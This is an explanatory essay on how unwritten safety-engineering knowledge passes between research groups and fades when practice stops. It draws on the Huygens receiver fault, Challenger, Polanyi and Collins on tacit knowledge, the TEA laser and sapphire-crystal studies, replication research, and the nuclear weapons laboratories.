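# How unwritten safety-engineering knowledge is passed on and lost between research communities

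## What tacit knowledge is and where safety engineering relies on it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot fully put, into words, diagrams or formulas. People can write down, store and copy explicit knowledge without meeting. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi brought the idea of tacit knowledge into the study of science in the 1950s. Since the 1970s, sociologists have used it to explain why one laboratory can follow another's published instructions and still fail. Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and spacecraft also rely on tacit knowledge, particularly when deciding whether to trust a good test result.

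### A test that no document called for

In 2000, NASA's Cassini spacecraft was carrying the European probe Huygens to Saturn, where the probe was to parachute to the moon Titan and radio its data to Cassini. The receiver on Cassini had passed extensive ground tests and a series of design reviews, and a version of it had already flown on a satellite. Boris Smeds, a radio engineer at the European Space Agency (ESA), still wanted to test it by transmitting from Earth a realistic imitation of the probe's signal.

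The mission committee at first refused, calling the test unnecessary. According to ESA's *Modest hero sparks team response* (2005), Smeds knew from an earlier rescue mission what equipment NASA's ground stations had, worked out that it was nearly sufficient for the test, and got approval six months later. The agreed plan was still to send only plain carrier tones. The Space Review's *How Huygens avoided disaster* describes Smeds writing a fuller test signal on an office computer and arguing for it until the others gave in, mostly because it was easy to do.

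The receiver lost data when tested with the full signal, a fault that carrier tones alone would not have revealed. Cassini and Huygens would be approaching each other at up to 5.5 kilometres per second, which raises the frequency of the radio signal (the Doppler effect) and slightly shortens the duration of each bit of data. The designers had allowed for the change in frequency, but the circuit that picked out the bits could not follow the change in timing. Widening one setting by less than 1 hertz would have fixed the fault before launch, but nobody could alter that software in flight, so the two agencies moved Cassini's path from 1,200 to 60,000 kilometres above Titan. Huygens landed in January 2005 and sent back pictures.

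ESA's inquiry board found that nobody had written down the Doppler requirements and that the review records contained no questions about them. A checklist based on the project's documents therefore could not have prompted Smeds to look for the problem. ESA credits Claudio Sollazzo, the Huygens operations manager, with first asking for the tests, and the physics was textbook material, so the discovery did not rest on one man's instinct. But someone had to sense that a passed test had left out the condition that mattered, and that judgment was not in the paperwork.

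### The words safety engineers use

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a seal that might let hot gas escape. Safety-critical engineering deals with systems whose failure can kill people or do serious damage. Assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that such a system is acceptably safe, and the practical skill inside that work is assurance judgement: deciding which hazards matter, what evidence would be enough, and when to distrust a result. (Huygens carried nobody, but Smeds was exercising the same skill.)

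A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. Certification is a formal statement by an authorized person that a system meets the requirements for use. Before each space shuttle flight, for example, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and higher-level managers added endorsements. A manager at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, signed such a certificate on 9 January 1986. Nineteen days later a booster seal failed, destroying the shuttle *Challenger* and killing its crew. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no mention of the seal problem in that certificate or in the several inches of paper documenting the full chain of readiness reviews.

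### Polanyi: knowing without being able to tell

Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." Cyclists, for example, keep their balance without being able to say how, and some hold wrong theories about it. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing focal awareness of what a person attends to from subsidiary awareness of what they rely on to attend to it. Someone feeling their way with a stick attends to the kerb and relies on the jerks against their palm. If they attend to their palm instead, they lose track of the kerb. Polanyi called knowledge tacit to the extent that people cannot name the particulars they rely on.

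Much of this knowledge is intellectual. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi held that the list is useless to a medical student who has not learnt to apply it at the bedside. He singled out "the art of testing" as combining hand and mind. A doctor who taps a patient's chest must be skilled at tapping, at hearing and feeling the result, and at interpreting it alongside other tests. An engineer relies on similar skills to decide whether a vibration trace looks healthy.

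Polanyi considered two objections to the idea that a skill cannot be fully told. The first is that researchers can film a skill and analyse the movements. He agreed that analysis helps, but the performer had the skill before anyone analysed it, and a learner who has practised every fragment must still find the knack of combining them. The second is that teachers can teach a skill. He answered that they can tell only part of it, because the pupil has to work out how to turn the instruction into the act, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not say. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reproduces a passage which concludes that apprentices absorb rules the master does not know, and that they can do so only by imitating uncritically, to some extent. This is awkward for safety work, since apprentices presumably pick up bad habits in the same way.

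### Collins's five kinds

Polanyi ended up holding that all knowledge has a tacit structure. That may be true, but it gives little help to somebody who wants to know what one particular team is missing. The sociologist Harry Collins asked a narrower question, about transfer. He had begun, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), by watching researchers try to copy a new laser. His working definition, from Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, counts as tacit whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot pass on, or have not passed on, in formulas, diagrams or instructions. The words "have not" matter, because they let in a good deal that somebody could write down tomorrow. Collins listed five kinds:

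- Concealed knowledge is what people keep back on purpose, or what a journal has no room for. The Italian firm that built the Huygens radio link regarded NASA's laboratory as a competitor and treated the design as proprietary.
- Mismatched salience arises when two parties attend to different variables, so that one does not know what to explain and the other does not know what to ask. NASA's engineers had designed for Doppler shifts for decades, and it did not occur to them that another team might not have.
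- Ostensive knowledge needs pointing, demonstrating or feeling. An inspector shows a trainee how dark a scorch mark has to be before it should cause worry.
- Unrecognised knowledge is something a person does without realising that it matters, and which a visitor copies without realising it either. A technician might always let a test rig warm up first, and trainees with the same habit would get sound readings.
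- Uncognised knowledge resembles the ability to form proper sentences in one's native language without knowing how. An experienced reviewer might hear that a colleague's answer is evasive and have no idea what gave it away.

Collins left open whether science will fully explain uncognised abilities. Some other kinds of tacit knowledge clearly do become explicit. For example, one NASA engineer said that looking at the receiver's circuit diagram would have revealed the Huygens fault immediately.

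The *Challenger* hearings contain an example of ostensive knowledge. On the night before the launch, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued against flying in the cold. He had personally inspected the boosters from the coldest launch so far, a year earlier at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and had found "jet black" grease between the seals over wide arcs of the joint. Somebody pointed out that a flight at 75 degrees had leaked too. Boisjoly replied that the cold one looked much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Later that evening he showed his managers the photographs, but they approved the launch.

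Engineers with tacit knowledge can still be wrong, which is a reason not to always defer to their unwritten judgement. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent years in the shuttle archives, found that Boisjoly had earlier agreed that Challenger's boosters were an acceptable risk. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference the night before the launch, and the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. Although Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken up in favour, people who had worked on the same boosters disagreed about whether to launch.

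### Knowledge in relations, bodies and groups

In the 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins regrouped tacit knowledge by why it is tacit, into three classes that Taber (2013) sets out in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge is unspoken only because of the relationships people happen to have with one another, and they could state it with more effort. It includes concealed, mismatched, ostensive and unrecognised knowledge. Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the human body and brain, such as a mechanic's feel for a bolt that is about to strip. Collins locates collective tacit knowledge, the strong class, in society, and holds that individuals draw on it only by taking part in the life of a group.

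Taber, a specialist in science education, thinks relational knowledge does not belong in the scheme, because something one person knows but doesn't mention is explicit for that person and unknown to everyone else. This seems philosophically right, but an engineering organisation still has reason to keep the category, because relational knowledge is the easiest kind to recover, by asking better questions or arranging a visit.

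Vaughan's archive work gives a good example of collective knowledge. In 1985 Boisjoly wrote a memo warning of "catastrophe". The Commission could obtain every document it wanted, but it misread this one as a cry of alarm. Inside NASA the word was a grade on a scale of failure effects, and more than 700 shuttle parts had the same grade as the boosters. Engineers there conveyed real worry through euphemisms, such as having "a bad day".

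Outsiders can learn such a language. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call the result interactional expertise, which is the ability to talk competently with the practitioners of a field without being able to practise it. The title of Collins's 2004 paper, *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, distinguishes it from both book learning and hands-on skill. Vaughan's experience gives a rough idea of the work this takes. She started in 1986 knowing nothing about shuttle engineering. She studied memos and risk charts, phoned engineers, including Boisjoly, when she got stuck, and put off interviewing the five key NASA managers until 1992, when she felt able to ask them informed questions.

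AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, depends on several communities that need this ability with one another:

- Safety-critical engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have the longest experience of assurance, and mostly do not build AI models.
- Academic AI researchers publish methods and train doctoral students.
- Safety teams at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind work directly on the most capable models, and much of what they learn stays inside the company.
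- Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and outside evaluators such as the non-profit METR, test models that other people built. NASA's reviewers were in a similar position with the Huygens receiver, judging a design they had not made and could not fully see.

### Is anything really shared?

Saying that a community has tacit knowledge assumes that its members share something, which the philosopher Stephen Turner doubts. *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994) criticizes a family of ideas, including tacit knowledge, that treat something hidden as shared by a group, and *Tacitness in Practice Theory* (2013) restates the case. Turner objects that the usual argument for a common framework, that people could not communicate or do science together without one, shows at most that each person needs something tacit, not that they all have the same thing. For them to have the same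 thing, tacit knowledge would have to be copied between people more accurately than ordinary speech, which is itself full of errors, and Turner finds no plausible way for this to happen.

On this view, training corrects people's performances until they look alike, though the habits underneath may differ from one person to the next. Learning from experience should produce even more variety, since nobody controls the feedback. In *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner, 2025), more than thirty years after the book, Turner still rejects any "magical mental transmission" and puts more weight on public objects, such as tools and standard parts, around which people form their own habits. Gulick (1998), in *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice*, objects that Turner's account is needlessly atomistic and relies on individual habit to explain everything.

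Collins took up Turner's critique in a 2001 chapter, "What is Tacit Knowledge?", and his account of collective knowledge in his 2010 book is in effect a reply. If the group holds the knowledge, no individual needs a perfect copy. Collins compares people in a society to neurons in a brain, and calls the individual a parasite on what the group knows. On this account, speaking a language well means staying in touch with other speakers as usage changes. Taber is not persuaded, and suggests that if people can detect the cues for how to act in a social setting, somebody could in principle write those cues down. Turner would presumably add that a group can act only through individual brains, so the question of mechanism remains.

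The *Challenger* record fits two explanations, so it does not settle which is right. Vaughan explains NASA's long acceptance of damaged seals by "categories of understanding" that managers and engineers shared through their profession. Turner could describe the same facts as similar habits that people formed through similar schooling and years of filling in the same risk charts.

Turner's and Collins's accounts have different practical implications, however. If Turner is right, two trainees who pass the same exercises may still disagree about the first case that resembles none of them. A training programme should therefore have people judge unfamiliar cases separately, then examine where they disagree. If Collins is right, the bigger danger is isolation, because an expert who leaves the group takes away an ability that will slowly go out of date. An organisation that hires one such person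 has not acquired what the group knew. It would do better to move several people, or to keep the old and new groups in contact.

Collins's and Turner's views also lead to different ways of keeping records. At NASA a "waiver" was a signed document showing that a problem had received an extra review, but the Commission took "waive" to mean "ignore". On Collins's view, an organisation should keep people who still use the word, because a glossary will not capture everything they do with it. On Turner's view, it should file the waiver with the photographs, the objections and a record of what happened on the next flight, so that later engineers can test their own habits against something public. An organisation can do both, but only the files will still be useful after everyone has left.

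## How laboratory skills pass from one group to another

Laboratories are a good place to study how tacit knowledge spreads, because a group that lacks it usually finds that its apparatus does not work. Collins followed two such cases nearly thirty years apart, the first involving a laser and the second a delicate measurement on crystals. In both, the learners had published descriptions, but most of them failed until they spent time with somebody who had already succeeded. A lack of tacit knowledge may explain these failures, but attempts to copy an experiment also fail when the paper leaves out ordinary details or the original result was wrong.

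### A laser that nobody built from the literature

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser. Nobody else had run a gas laser above about half of atmospheric pressure, because at higher pressures the current tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians sent the current across the laser's axis in pulses too short for an arc to build up. They first got this to work in early 1968, but the laser stayed classified for two years. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and somebody who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

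*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the design of the TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, Collins asked each laboratory he visited for the names of others, and found seven that had built the laser or were trying to. He also sent a questionnaire to every British physics department, checked grant applications and searched citations, but found nobody he had missed. He interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at the five in North America from which the technique had come.

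Nobody Harry Collins interviewed had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even using unpublished reports, though several had tried. The first journal article appeared in June 1970, and papers citing it followed at about thirteen a quarter, but scientists used them mainly to keep track of who had done what. One later article was unusually detailed, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. Before following it, an American laboratory phoned its authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

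Collins counted twelve transfers of know-how that went into the early lasers. Four involved someone moving for a long period, such as on a fellowship or a student placement, and the rest relied on visits and phone calls. Eleven of the twelve were between people who already had some connection. Six continued earlier exchanges of information, and one came about because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone at the source laboratory. The only link that began with an unsolicited letter seemed fragile until student placements strengthened it.

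Even a friendly visit was often not enough, because the builders did not fully understand their own machines. One had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. Only long experience allowed a scientist at the Canadian laboratory to see that another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought unimportant. A British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

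For one laser model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes' curved shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins put the loss at perhaps six months and £2,000, which the two British laboratories could have avoided by talking to each other. The struggling laboratory had the right equations but did not know how far it could depart from them, which is also much of what a safety engineer needs to know about a tolerance.

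Nearly everyone told Collins that visitors were welcome to look around, and nobody reported an outright refusal. But some laboratories answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, so visitors who didn't know what to ask missed information they needed. One scientist described telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". People admitted to this tactic only when pressed on technical details. The exception was a British defence laboratory that helped most of the others, apparently because it was too far ahead to fear competition from universities. AI companies have commercial reasons to be just as guarded with visitors as the laboratories that withheld information.

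Every laboratory that passed the skill on had built a working laser itself. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. Two attempts are not many, but they are a reason to doubt that managers or trainers who can only describe a skill can pass it on within an organisation.

The study was small, and Collins acknowledged that a new experimental technique was probably an unusually good place to look for tacit knowledge. He also did not rule out that somebody might one day build the laser from publications. Secrecy makes the result harder to interpret, because the articles left out some things that were hard to put into words and others that their authors had kept back. A reader who fails to build the laser cannot tell which kind of information was missing.

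### Twenty years of trying to match Moscow

In the second case, the people with the skill eventually set out to teach it. A sapphire crystal rings like a bell when set vibrating. Its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. Q equals π times the number of vibrations before the movement shrinks to about 37% of its starting size. Physicists planning new detectors for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, wanted mirrors with a high Q because such mirrors would add less noise.

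For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million in sapphire at room temperature. The crystals that Collins saw vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so with a Q of 400 million they would ring for about 53 minutes before the movement shrank to 37% of its initial size. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match the Russian results, but until the summer of 1999 none had achieved a Q above about 50 million, which corresponds to less than seven minutes of ringing.

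The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, pumps out the surrounding air, makes the crystal vibrate with an electric field, and uses a laser to track how the vibration fades. Some of the energy leaks into the thread, the clamp that holds it and any remaining air, and because every leak lowers the reading, the skill lies in preventing these leaks.

Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian experimenter whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked for a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov returned in 1999 with another crystal, and in mid-June, after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q of more than 100 million. They got a similar result from American-grown sapphire, which made it much less likely that the Russians' results came from special crystals, as some Western physicists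 had suspected. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Glasgow changed several practices after working with Checkhov. The last column of the table shows which kinds of tacit knowledge Collins assigned them to.

| | Glasgow's earlier practice | Checkhov's practice | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Pump for about two and a half hours before every run | Pump for half as long, and save the best vacuum for the final measurement | Concealed, or mismatched salience |
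| Length of thread | Similar to the suspensions planned for full-scale detectors | As short as possible | Concealed, or mismatched salience |
| Clamp | Knew that clamping mattered | Make repeated tiny adjustments | Ostensive |
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk, with polished tungsten for final runs | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |
| Grease on the thread | A laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from the experimenter's skin | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |

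A crystal loses the most energy to the thread when their natural frequencies match. A short thread's natural frequencies are further apart, so a match is less likely and fewer set-ups are wasted. An outsider might well assume the length was chosen for convenience. The clamp also had to grip the thread sharply where it entered, without cutting it. An author can write that clamping is important but has no unit for how much care to take, and the Glasgow group learned how much was needed by watching.

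Getting the grease right was harder still. Too little made the thread stick and slip, and too much made the crystal wobble. One Glasgow experimenter judged from the faint band left on a crystal that he had used slightly too little. Some people's skin grease worked reliably and others' did not, so the laboratory notebook recorded a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

Some of this was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues, published in English in 1985, recommended a fatty film where the thread touched the crystal, and suggested pork fat. It also showed a crystal hanging on a very short thread, in a drawing that Collins thought readers could easily take for a rough sketch. Western groups could have read about both details but had no way of knowing that these were the ones to copy exactly.

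The leader of the Glasgow team, whom Collins calls Donald, said that above all they learned patience. His group had been tempted to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same value. Checkhov would go on for days, making tiny changes to the set-up, before he believed a figure. This is close to assurance judgement, because Checkhov knew that results could agree and all be wrong in the same way.

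### Trust before the measurement

By January 1999 the Glasgow group still had not seen a high Q, either in Moscow or at home. Checkhov had left them a crystal that he said was good, but over three weeks they had tried 20 suspensions without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they emailed him, he replied that he had checked the Moscow notebooks and that the crystal was not as good as he had told them. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, people would take such a sequence almost as disproof. Donald still believed Checkhov, because he had watched him correctly predict that one change would improve a reading and another would spoil it.

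This trust mattered because anyone copying a difficult experiment has to decide how long to keep trying before concluding that the original result is false. One physicist told Collins that lining up a helium–neon laser takes so much patience that someone who did not know it could work would never believe it. Western physicists had less reason to persist with the sapphire before they met the Russians. They found it hard to rank Russian laboratories, and the Cold War had left few personal ties. The influential Caltech theorist Kip Thorne supported Braginsky, but Braginsky had also publicly disagreed with the American experimentalist Robert Dicke over an earlier result, a dispute that some Americans thought he had never fully settled.

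Trust like Donald's could just as easily keep a group pursuing an error, though in this case the physics limited the danger. Energy can leave a crystal in many ways, but hardly anything can feed it in unnoticed at exactly the right frequency, so an honest mistake nearly always makes the Q too low. Collins notes that cheating, however, would have been very easy. Errors in safety tests, by contrast, often make the result look too good, because a badly designed test misses the fault, as the ground tests of the Huygens receiver did. A team that learns bad habits from a trusted colleague may therefore see no sign that anything is wrong.

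### How a craft becomes routine

Difficult techniques do not always stay difficult. Collins describes four ways in which they become routine:

- People meet, and what was not obvious becomes obvious. Once the Glasgow group had seen how short the thread was, they could tell anybody else. This works for knowledge that people conceal, do not think to mention, or need to demonstrate.
- Researchers come to understand why a habit matters and can then write it down. Donald, for example, thought that silk was forgiving because it compresses slightly in the clamp, whereas tungsten is too hard to do so.
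- The skill spreads through the community by contact while remaining tacit, until enough people have it that nobody finds it remarkable.
- Somebody builds the skill into equipment that a user can simply switch on. Two Canadian firms were soon manufacturing TEA lasers, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own.

If a skill has spread only through personal contact, an organisation loses it when the experts leave. A written explanation or a machine that does the work remains after they go, but the machine's users may not know which parts matter when it starts to behave oddly.

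Collins also proposed publishing how hard a result was to get, which is easier than arranging a laboratory visit. The idea came from *Inside knowledge*, in which Pinch, Collins and Carborne (1996) observed veterinary surgery and suggested "hardness" as a rough measure of skill. They called such measures second-order because a figure for difficulty describes a skill without teaching it. In a sample entry Collins wrote for a physics paper, with invented figures, a group needed 17 months and around 165 runs, each lasting about a day, to get its first result. It now needs about 7 two-hour runs for each new sample, with a range of roughly 1 to 13. A newcomer who had failed 30 times would know from this entry that it was too early to doubt the result.

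Collins conceded that under current conventions, recording the number of attempts would look like an admission of weakness. Safety teams would still have good reason to do it. If testers needed 165 attempts to find a known fault, a clean result from two days of testing means little, and readers can judge this only if somebody recorded the attempts. In fields where chance can produce a positive result, however, the record is harder to interpret, because 164 failures followed by one success could also be a false finding.

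### When a copy fails for other reasons

A failed replication alone is weak evidence of tacit knowledge. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* notes that the original finding may instead have been a fluke, or the replication may have had too small a sample or a flawed design. A sceptic of the replication can always claim that only the original scientists had the necessary skill.

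The *Nature* editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) called the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". It retold the sapphire story as a search for the right grease, which ended when Western researchers noticed a Russian running the thread across his nose. This doesn't explain the whole gap between the groups, because a single missing tip could have been passed on in a footnote. According to Collins, the Glasgow group also used ordinary lard, and learned about thread length, vacuum and patience during the same visits.

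Nature's editorial also reported the biologist Mina Bissell's warning that a drive to repeat published experiments could unfairly discredit scientists whose techniques take practice to learn. That could well happen, but people whose results are false can also blame failed replications on a lack of practice. A reader pointed out in a comment beneath the editorial that supporters of STAP cells, a supposed shortcut to making stem cells, seemed to be using this defence. Nature had retracted the STAP papers three months earlier.

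Much of what papers omit could easily be put into words. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, describe a plan to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. They could not write a full protocol for any of the 193 without asking the original authors. The gaps included catalogue numbers, the density of cells in a dish, and the number of days between an injection and a measurement. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and unhelpful or silent for 32%. The team completed only 50 of the experiments. Most of the missing information was relational knowledge in Collins's later scheme, and a longer methods section could have included it.

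Psychologists have tested whether better instructions make failed replications succeed. In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) chose ten replications whose designs had concerned the original researchers beforehand. Only one of the ten had found a statistically significant effect. The team revised the protocols, had experts review them, and ran the old and new versions in several laboratories each. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the median effect was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones. This is strong evidence against blaming the protocols, but weaker evidence against blaming missing skill, because reviewers can correct only what is, or could be, written in a protocol.

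Protzko and Schooler (2020), in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, used 100 replications of five studies to test whether researchers with a higher h-index, a score based on how many papers somebody has published and how often others cite them, were better at replicating effects. They were not, and in one of the five studies they found smaller effects. But the h-index is a poor measure of how well somebody runs an experimental session, and a student may have run the session. Four of the five effects were also absent from the laboratories' combined data, so there may have been nothing for a skilled experimenter to find.

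*A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* provides some evidence on the other side. It re-examines a large psychology replication project whose organisers had rated in advance how much expertise each study needed. Among studies rated as needing moderate or greater expertise, most replications found effects close to zero and a few found medium to large ones. Studies needing less expertise did not show this pattern. The replicators' lack of skill could explain the difference, but so could a tendency for elaborate experiments to produce more false findings in the first place.

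For *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) followed 16 Dutch replication projects, interviewed all the lead researchers and about 20 of their colleagues, and observed six experiments in progress. Most replicators at first expected to follow a recipe. One considered the original paper very good but could not have repeated its analysis without talking to the authors. Researchers sometimes needed a video call to explain even new protocols that were written to be shared. An assistant whose job was to put participants under stress learned to be "strict and cold" by copying her supervisor, who also liked trainees to go through the stressful procedure themselves.

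Tacit knowledge clearly played a part in these projects, but it was not necessarily the reason a replication failed. This is hard to settle because of what Collins named the experimenters' regress. Judging whether an experiment was done competently requires knowing the right result, but finding the right result requires a competent experiment. The laser builders escaped the regress because anybody can see whether a laser works. The Dutch psychologists tried to escape it by registering in advance what they would count as success. In one project, where the original study had reported a rate of 98%, the team argued over whether to require 75% or 50%, and the advocate of 50% gave way, partly to satisfy future reviewers. In another, the members agreed about the data but could not agree on whether they had replicated the effect. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues found that the teams rarely went on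 to decide what a failed replication meant for the underlying theory.

The evidence for tacit knowledge is much stronger when people who failed using the written account later succeed after working with an expert, on a test whose outcome everyone accepts. The sapphire case comes close to this standard, but it was not a controlled experiment, since by 1999 the Glasgow group also had another year of practice and a different crystal. An Australian group also briefly reported in July 1999 that it had matched the Russian results independently, so learning from the Russians in person was not the only way. Safety judgement seldom gets such a clear test, because serious accidents are rare and a system that has not failed may be safe or just lucky. This makes it hard to check a team's claim to special unwritten skill.

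An organisation can still find out what its documents leave out by asking other people to repeat the work. One researcher in the Dutch study had her students try to repeat her earlier experiments. They usually could not, which she said was a lesson for her too. A safety team could test a hazard analysis in the same way. It would give the file to engineers who did not write it, ask them to reach the conclusion again, and record every question they need to ask the author while the author is still available.

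## How expertise fades when the practice stops

The laser builders and crystal physicists wanted a skill that people elsewhere still used, but a skill can also fade in the place that invented it once people stop practising. The best-documented case is the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which have not exploded a weapon since 1992 but must still certify every year that ageing weapons are reliable. Their staff need sound judgement about reliability as much as ever, but no longer have the test explosions that used to correct it.

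### The case for "uninvention"

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged the common claim that the bomb cannot be uninvented because nobody can erase what physicists know. They agreed that explicit knowledge will survive anything short of social catastrophe, because so many copies exist. But tacit knowledge is lost when the people who have it die, unless they pass it on, and skills decay without practice. A country that stopped designing weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, would still have the diagrams and reports but would have to reinvent whatever they left out.

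Reinventing a lost skill may be no easier than inventing it was. It may also be impossible to tell whether people have recovered the old skill or developed a different one. For example, some archaeologists believe they have relearned how Stone Age people chipped flint, but they cannot watch the original toolmakers to check.

Attempts to copy the first atomic bombs offer a rough test of whether tacit knowledge mattered. If it did, copying should have been slow even for a country that had the documents, and the copy should have differed from the original. The two sociologists summarised what happened in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of one. Stalin gave the work of copying it top priority, but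 it took Soviet designers four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original. Britain also began by copying, but took longer than the wartime project and ended up with a significantly different design.

A second American laboratory, Livermore, opened in California in 1952. Its staff had security clearances and could read everything Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon, and they got on so badly with the Los Alamos staff that working together in person was difficult. Livermore's first efforts failed. This looks like the sapphire story on a larger scale, except that some of Livermore's difficulties came from its choice not to simply repeat what Los Alamos had done.

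These histories are weak evidence on their own. The Soviet Union had to build a new industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Britain fits the argument poorly, because it was slow even though several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb. By 1995, five countries besides the United States had exploded a weapon, mostly with little help from people who had worked on earlier programmes. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that at first sight this record suggests tacit knowledge hardly matters.

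### Judging when to trust a simulation

Their stronger evidence came from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, which covered only unclassified matters. MacKenzie gives the details in *Knowing Machines*, a book that includes a version of the study. Designers relied on simulation programs, called codes, of between 100,000 and a million lines. The physics in the codes was well established, but every code left some things out and approximated others, so designers refused to use a new code until it had reproduced the results of past tests.

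Codes sometimes gave the right answer without anyone knowing why. One designer explained that several models could fit the same test result, and that a model which looked fine in one set of circumstances might be completely wrong in another, with no warning of when it would fail. Experienced designers had a feel for which parts of a code to believe.

One designer tried to put the judgement that design requires into a classified textbook, but gave up because it was "too dynamic". Newcomers learned by working alongside senior designers and having their proposals criticised in review. The reviews were harsh enough that one designer had seen men in tears. Someone with the right physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. A dozen retirements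 within a few years would have removed a large share of them.

The laboratories had already gone without tests once, when the United States stopped testing for three years from 1958. Older staff recalled that people came to rely on the codes more and to believe them more, especially as some senior colleagues left towards the end. One said that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an experiment showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated one effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons.

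This episode is the most important part of the study for safety work. When people at the laboratories lost their evidence, they became more confident rather than more cautious, because the codes kept producing answers and nothing contradicted them. The staff who might have objected from experience were also leaving. This is only one episode, and people described it some thirty years later, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything specific to weapons.

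MacKenzie advised taking the designers' testimony with "a pinch of salt", since some of it came from people who opposed a test ban and had a strong reason to call their own judgement irreplaceable. In 1993, 22 current and retired members of Los Alamos met to discuss its future. One feared there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons". Someone also suggested that, without tests, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons, and the record shows no disagreement. This is surprising coming from a weapons laboratory, although it would also have worked as an argument for more tests.

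MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their conclusion. Later programmes know that the task is possible, so they have reason to persist after early failures. They can also hire people with related skills from other industries, and a programme with modest aims might need less expertise. These objections weaken the claim that a whole technology could vanish. They don't rule out the more modest claim that an institution can keep its buildings, files and authority while losing some of the judgement that made its certificates worth having. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this accidental uninvention and thought it quite plausible.

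### What Sims found missing

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist who has worked at Los Alamos, replied to the uninvention argument in 2007 by pointing out that weapons knowledge is spread over many specialties, of which design is only one. The retirement of a few dozen designers would do harm, but it would not erase all of that knowledge. This may help explain why Britain was slow despite its contacts, since the few scientists who returned could bring back only the parts of the work that each had done.

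Sims also argued that some knowledge changes form when practice changes, rather than vanishing. For example, designers used to adjust their codes after each test until the codes matched the measurements, so the codes still contain some of what people learned from tests that nobody will repeat. But new users inherit the adjustments without the reasoning behind them. They can still get good answers from the codes, but they have more trouble seeing when an answer should not be trusted.

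According to Sims, cooperation did decay between the designers, who are mostly physicists, and the engineers who turn a design into something a factory can make. This cooperation depends on what he called transactional knowledge, the largely tacit knowledge that two specialist groups use to negotiate and combine their work. It overlaps with interactional expertise, but two groups can understand each other's language well and still not know how to reach a decision together. Each needs a sense of what the other can give up, how much notice it needs, and whether by "difficult" it means expensive or impossible. When the designers and engineers worked together less often, they lost some of this knowledge and later had to relearn it.

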